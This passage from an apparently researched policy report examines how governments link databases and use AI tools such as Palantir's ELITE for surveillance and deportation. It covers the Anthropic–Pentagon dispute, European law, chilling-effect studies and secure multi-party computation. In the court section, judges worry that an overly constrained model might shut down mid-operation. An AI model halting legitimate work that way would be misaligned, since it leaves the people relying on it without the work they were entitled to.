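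Texas checked more than 18 million voters against the system and reported 2,724 "potential noncitizens", or about one in 6,600. In Travis County, which includes Austin, about a quarter of the people on the list had already given the state proof of citizenship. With so many voters checked, even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would put about 1,800 citizens on the list.

In January 2026, the Justice Department told a court that a DOGE employee at the Social Security Administration had signed a "voter data agreement" with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency had found no evidence that the group received any data. Even so, the incident bears more directly on how authoritarian rule begins than most function creep does, because a party that can use official records to discredit an election it lost may be able to stay in office.

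### Data from brokers

Data brokers are companies that collect personal information from sources such as phone apps and sell it. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not cover data anyone can buy.

Gizmodo reports that the Department of Homeland Security has bought location data from advertisements on mobile phones. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that three of its agencies had broken the law by using such data without first assessing the effect on privacy. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require a warrant for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

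In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that mass analysis of data bought by the government "actually isn't illegal" and that it had not been useful before AI. The second claim is an exaggeration, because agencies were paying for the data well before they had language models. But they mostly used it to look up particular people or places, and few legal rules cover a government that wants to analyse everybody.

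### Documented uses of AI and predictions

Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI systems includes a tool from Palantir, an American data analysis company, that uses language models to summarise tips from the public. ICE also uses a Palantir application called ELITE. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE shows possible targets for deportation on a map, opens a file on each one, and scores how likely the person is to live at a given address. Some of the addresses come from the department that runs Medicaid. Immigration officers also carry an app that identifies people from a photo of their face.

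Scoring an address is not sophisticated AI, but the Dutch register was useful to the German police because its addresses were accurate. Although the United States never built such a register, the American tool works out likely addresses from several incomplete files.

Other claims are predictions or accounts of what officials intend. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) discusses reports that DOGE might be building one central database, but most of the documented cases are transfers between particular agencies. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Trahan, 2026), a report from a Democratic member of Congress, warns that the government is merging facial recognition and social media scans with tax and health records. Amodei said AI makes it possible to compile a profile of every American's movements, contacts and opinions. The data and tools to do this exist, and deportation officers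 have received addresses from Medicaid, but no public evidence shows that the government has used AI to compile such profiles.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public conflict arose in 2026 over who may use AI to analyse bought data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban was purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor technically enforce the terms.

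In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reports that the talks failed over bulk data on Americans, which could include search histories, movements and credit card payments. People briefed on the talks said Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise about commercial data.

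A senior government official argued in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the banned categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. A Pentagon spokesman also said, in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal".

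That assurance did not resolve Anthropic's concern, because the analysis that worried the company is probably legal. A department could keep a promise to obey the law and still feed a model location data it had bought on a whole city's residents. But the official's complaint has some force, because a contract that bans "mass surveillance" without defining it leaves a private company to decide what the military may do, and voters cannot remove the company's directors.

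On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which he later made under two laws. The company challenged both designations.

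| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Preliminary ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Found unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the second law, 2–1 |

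The courts disagreed about how risky the restrictions were. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority in Washington on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to its models once the military installed them, and that the government conceded the models were no riskier than other AI models. It also noted that the department kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.

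On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

The cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses a request. Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal may delay a surveillance programme but is unlikely to prevent it. If the designation stands, other suppliers will also know that they could be designated for refusing.

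### Britain, Germany and the European Union

British intelligence agencies are allowed to hold "bulk personal datasets", files mostly about people of no interest to them. They did so secretly for years, and in 2016 a tribunal ruled that the practice had been unlawful until the government admitted to it in 2015. Parliament then required a minister and a senior judge to approve each warrant. A 2024 law relaxed this requirement for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted material for training AI. Once a judge has approved a category of such data, the agency itself can authorise datasets within it.

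Germany's constitutional court has dealt most directly with the difference between holding records and analysing them. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police use software to analyse their databases. Hesse was already using a Palantir system thousands of times a year. The court held that automated analysis intrudes on people's rights separately from the collection of their data, because it can produce new knowledge about them. It said the police need stronger grounds as the method becomes more powerful and the data wider. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until September to rewrite its own.

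The ruling rejected premise 3 as a matter of law but did not ban the software. Hesse passed a new law and kept its system. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia also use Palantir's products, and Baden-Württemberg authorised their use in November 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. Four of them matter here:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
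- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as faces.

Police may not use live facial recognition in public places either, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act exempts national security entirely. Its ban on inferring people's opinions covers inferences from faces but not from posts or purchases, for which people have to rely on general data protection law. The Act's list of banned practices does not include merging government databases.

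### Whether separate files protected anyone

One view is that keeping government files separate never protected people much. American agencies were matching payrolls against welfare rolls by the late 1970s, using the Social Security number as a common identifier. In 1943, the Census Bureau needed only about a week to find Japanese Americans by ancestry. Homeland Security took only months to connect SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, to Social Security records. On this view, AI changes little, and the only real protection is a government that obeys the law.

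The opposing view is that cost and obscurity were the main protection. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this in 1989, when it refused to make the FBI release a summary of a man's criminal record. Each entry was already public in some courthouse, but the court saw a vast difference between scattered papers and a single computerised summary, which would destroy the records' "practical obscurity". JD Supra's *Federal “Information Silos” Protect Privacy* uses the same argument for keeping federal files separate. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Stuessy, 2023) describes the related "mosaic effect", in which harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined.

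The evidence supports both views, for different people. Separate files did little to protect a person whom officials already wanted to find, since a few clerks could make the necessary enquiries. They did much more to protect the great majority, whom nobody was looking for, because checking everyone took too much work. If an IRS clerk needed ten minutes to examine each of ICE's 1.28 million requests properly, the work would take about 213,000 hours, or nearly 120 clerks for a year. In effect, the tax law requires the agency to do that work, and Judge Pillard objected that the IRS had used automation to avoid it.

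If this is right, a legislature can restore some of the old protection by requiring a person to review each request. But AI can draft the justification for each request, and a tired official can approve hundreds in an hour, so the rule would also need to limit the number of requests.

### Evidence of chilling effects

Some of the best evidence on how people react to linked databases comes from Secure Communities, a US federal programme that automatically sent fingerprints from local jails to the immigration authorities. The government introduced it county by county between 2008 and 2013, so researchers could compare counties that already had it with counties that did not. The economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang found that Hispanic households headed by citizens became less likely to claim food stamps or sign up for subsidised health insurance after the programme reached their county.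 These citizens could not be deported themselves, but they seem to have feared that contact with one agency would expose relatives or friends to another.

Jon Penney studied how people reacted to the June 2013 revelations about the National Security Agency's surveillance. He found that monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism fell from about 3 million to 2.2 million within two months and had not fully recovered a year later. This is good evidence that people avoided reading about sensitive subjects, but not that they changed how they voted or protested.

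A 2025 trial in Boston examined how State Department and Homeland Security officials had looked for foreign students and academics to deport because of their views on Israel and Gaza. The officials had taken thousands of names from an anonymous website. Academics testified that they had stopped writing on the subject or cancelled trips abroad. The judge ruled that the government had deliberately chilled constitutionally protected speech. Reporters had described an AI tool for scanning students' posts, but the testimony was mostly about analysts who wrote reports on people one at a time.

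Fear of being identified doesn't always keep people from protesting. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Budapest's Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. More than 100,000 people marched in June, probably the largest crowd in the event's history, and the police announced afterwards that they would not fine the participants. As in Kuran's model, joining the march became safer as more people did.

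### Resistance by courts, states and cities

Judges have enforced the older laws in several cases, but usually after agencies had shared the data, as in the tax case. Rulings may also protect only those who sued. More than half the states handed over their food stamp records, so whether the federal government has a family's application depends largely on where the family lives.

States have also directly refused to hand over data. The Justice Department sued California and many other states for their full voter rolls, including partial Social Security numbers. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case against California and warned that collecting such data centrally could discourage people from registering to vote. Illinois found in 2025 that a company running number-plate cameras had let federal border agents search the state's data in breach of state law. The company suspended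 its federal pilot programmes, and several cities cancelled their contracts with it. In 2019 San Francisco had banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition.

Resistance to linking government databases is possible in the United States because power is divided, unlike in the occupied Netherlands or Xinjiang. It is weaker where states rely on federal money, since the March 2025 executive order claims access to the data of any state programme that receives it. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Tech Policy Press, wants Congress to raise the penalties in the Privacy Act, let more people sue and narrow the exceptions. Such a bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

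### Linkage without pooling

Agencies can sometimes get the benefits of linking records without showing the records to anyone. Researchers did this in 2015 in the Estonian study of working students that Garfinkel describes. They needed about ten million tax records and half a million education records, but tax secrecy prevented them from combining the two directly.

They used secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on data that none of them can read. The simplest version splits each number into random parts. Suppose a student earns €1,200 a month and the system uses remainders after division by 10,000:

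1. The tax office picks two random numbers, 3,481 and 9,027, and calculates a third, 8,692, so that the three add up to 21,200, which leaves a remainder of 1,200.
2. It sends one part to each of three servers run by different organisations. One or even two of the parts reveal nothing about the income.
3. It splits a second student's income of €900 into 5,110, 2,345 and 3,445 in the same way.
4. Each server adds the two parts it holds and keeps the remainder, which gives 8,591, 1,372 and 2,137.
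5. The servers publish these results. They add up to 12,100, which leaves 2,100, the correct total of the two incomes.

Matching a tax record to an education record works on the same principle, but it takes more steps and the servers have to exchange more random-looking numbers. The Estonian data protection authority decided that nobody would see any personal data, so the researchers did not need a permit to process it.

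The method protects people only while the organisations that run the servers refuse to combine their parts of the data. In Estonia, two of the three organisations were government bodies, so a government that controlled them would need to pressure only one private company. The method also would not stop the three operators from agreeing to use the servers to answer a harmful question.

Deportation officers need names and addresses, so a system that reveals only totals is no use to them. A related technique is better suited to fraud checks. It lets two agencies compare lists, such as a register of deaths and a list of pension recipients, and find the people who appear on both without learning anything about anyone else. A government that only wanted to stop improper payments could do much of its checking this way, without giving any official "full and prompt access" to everybody's records.
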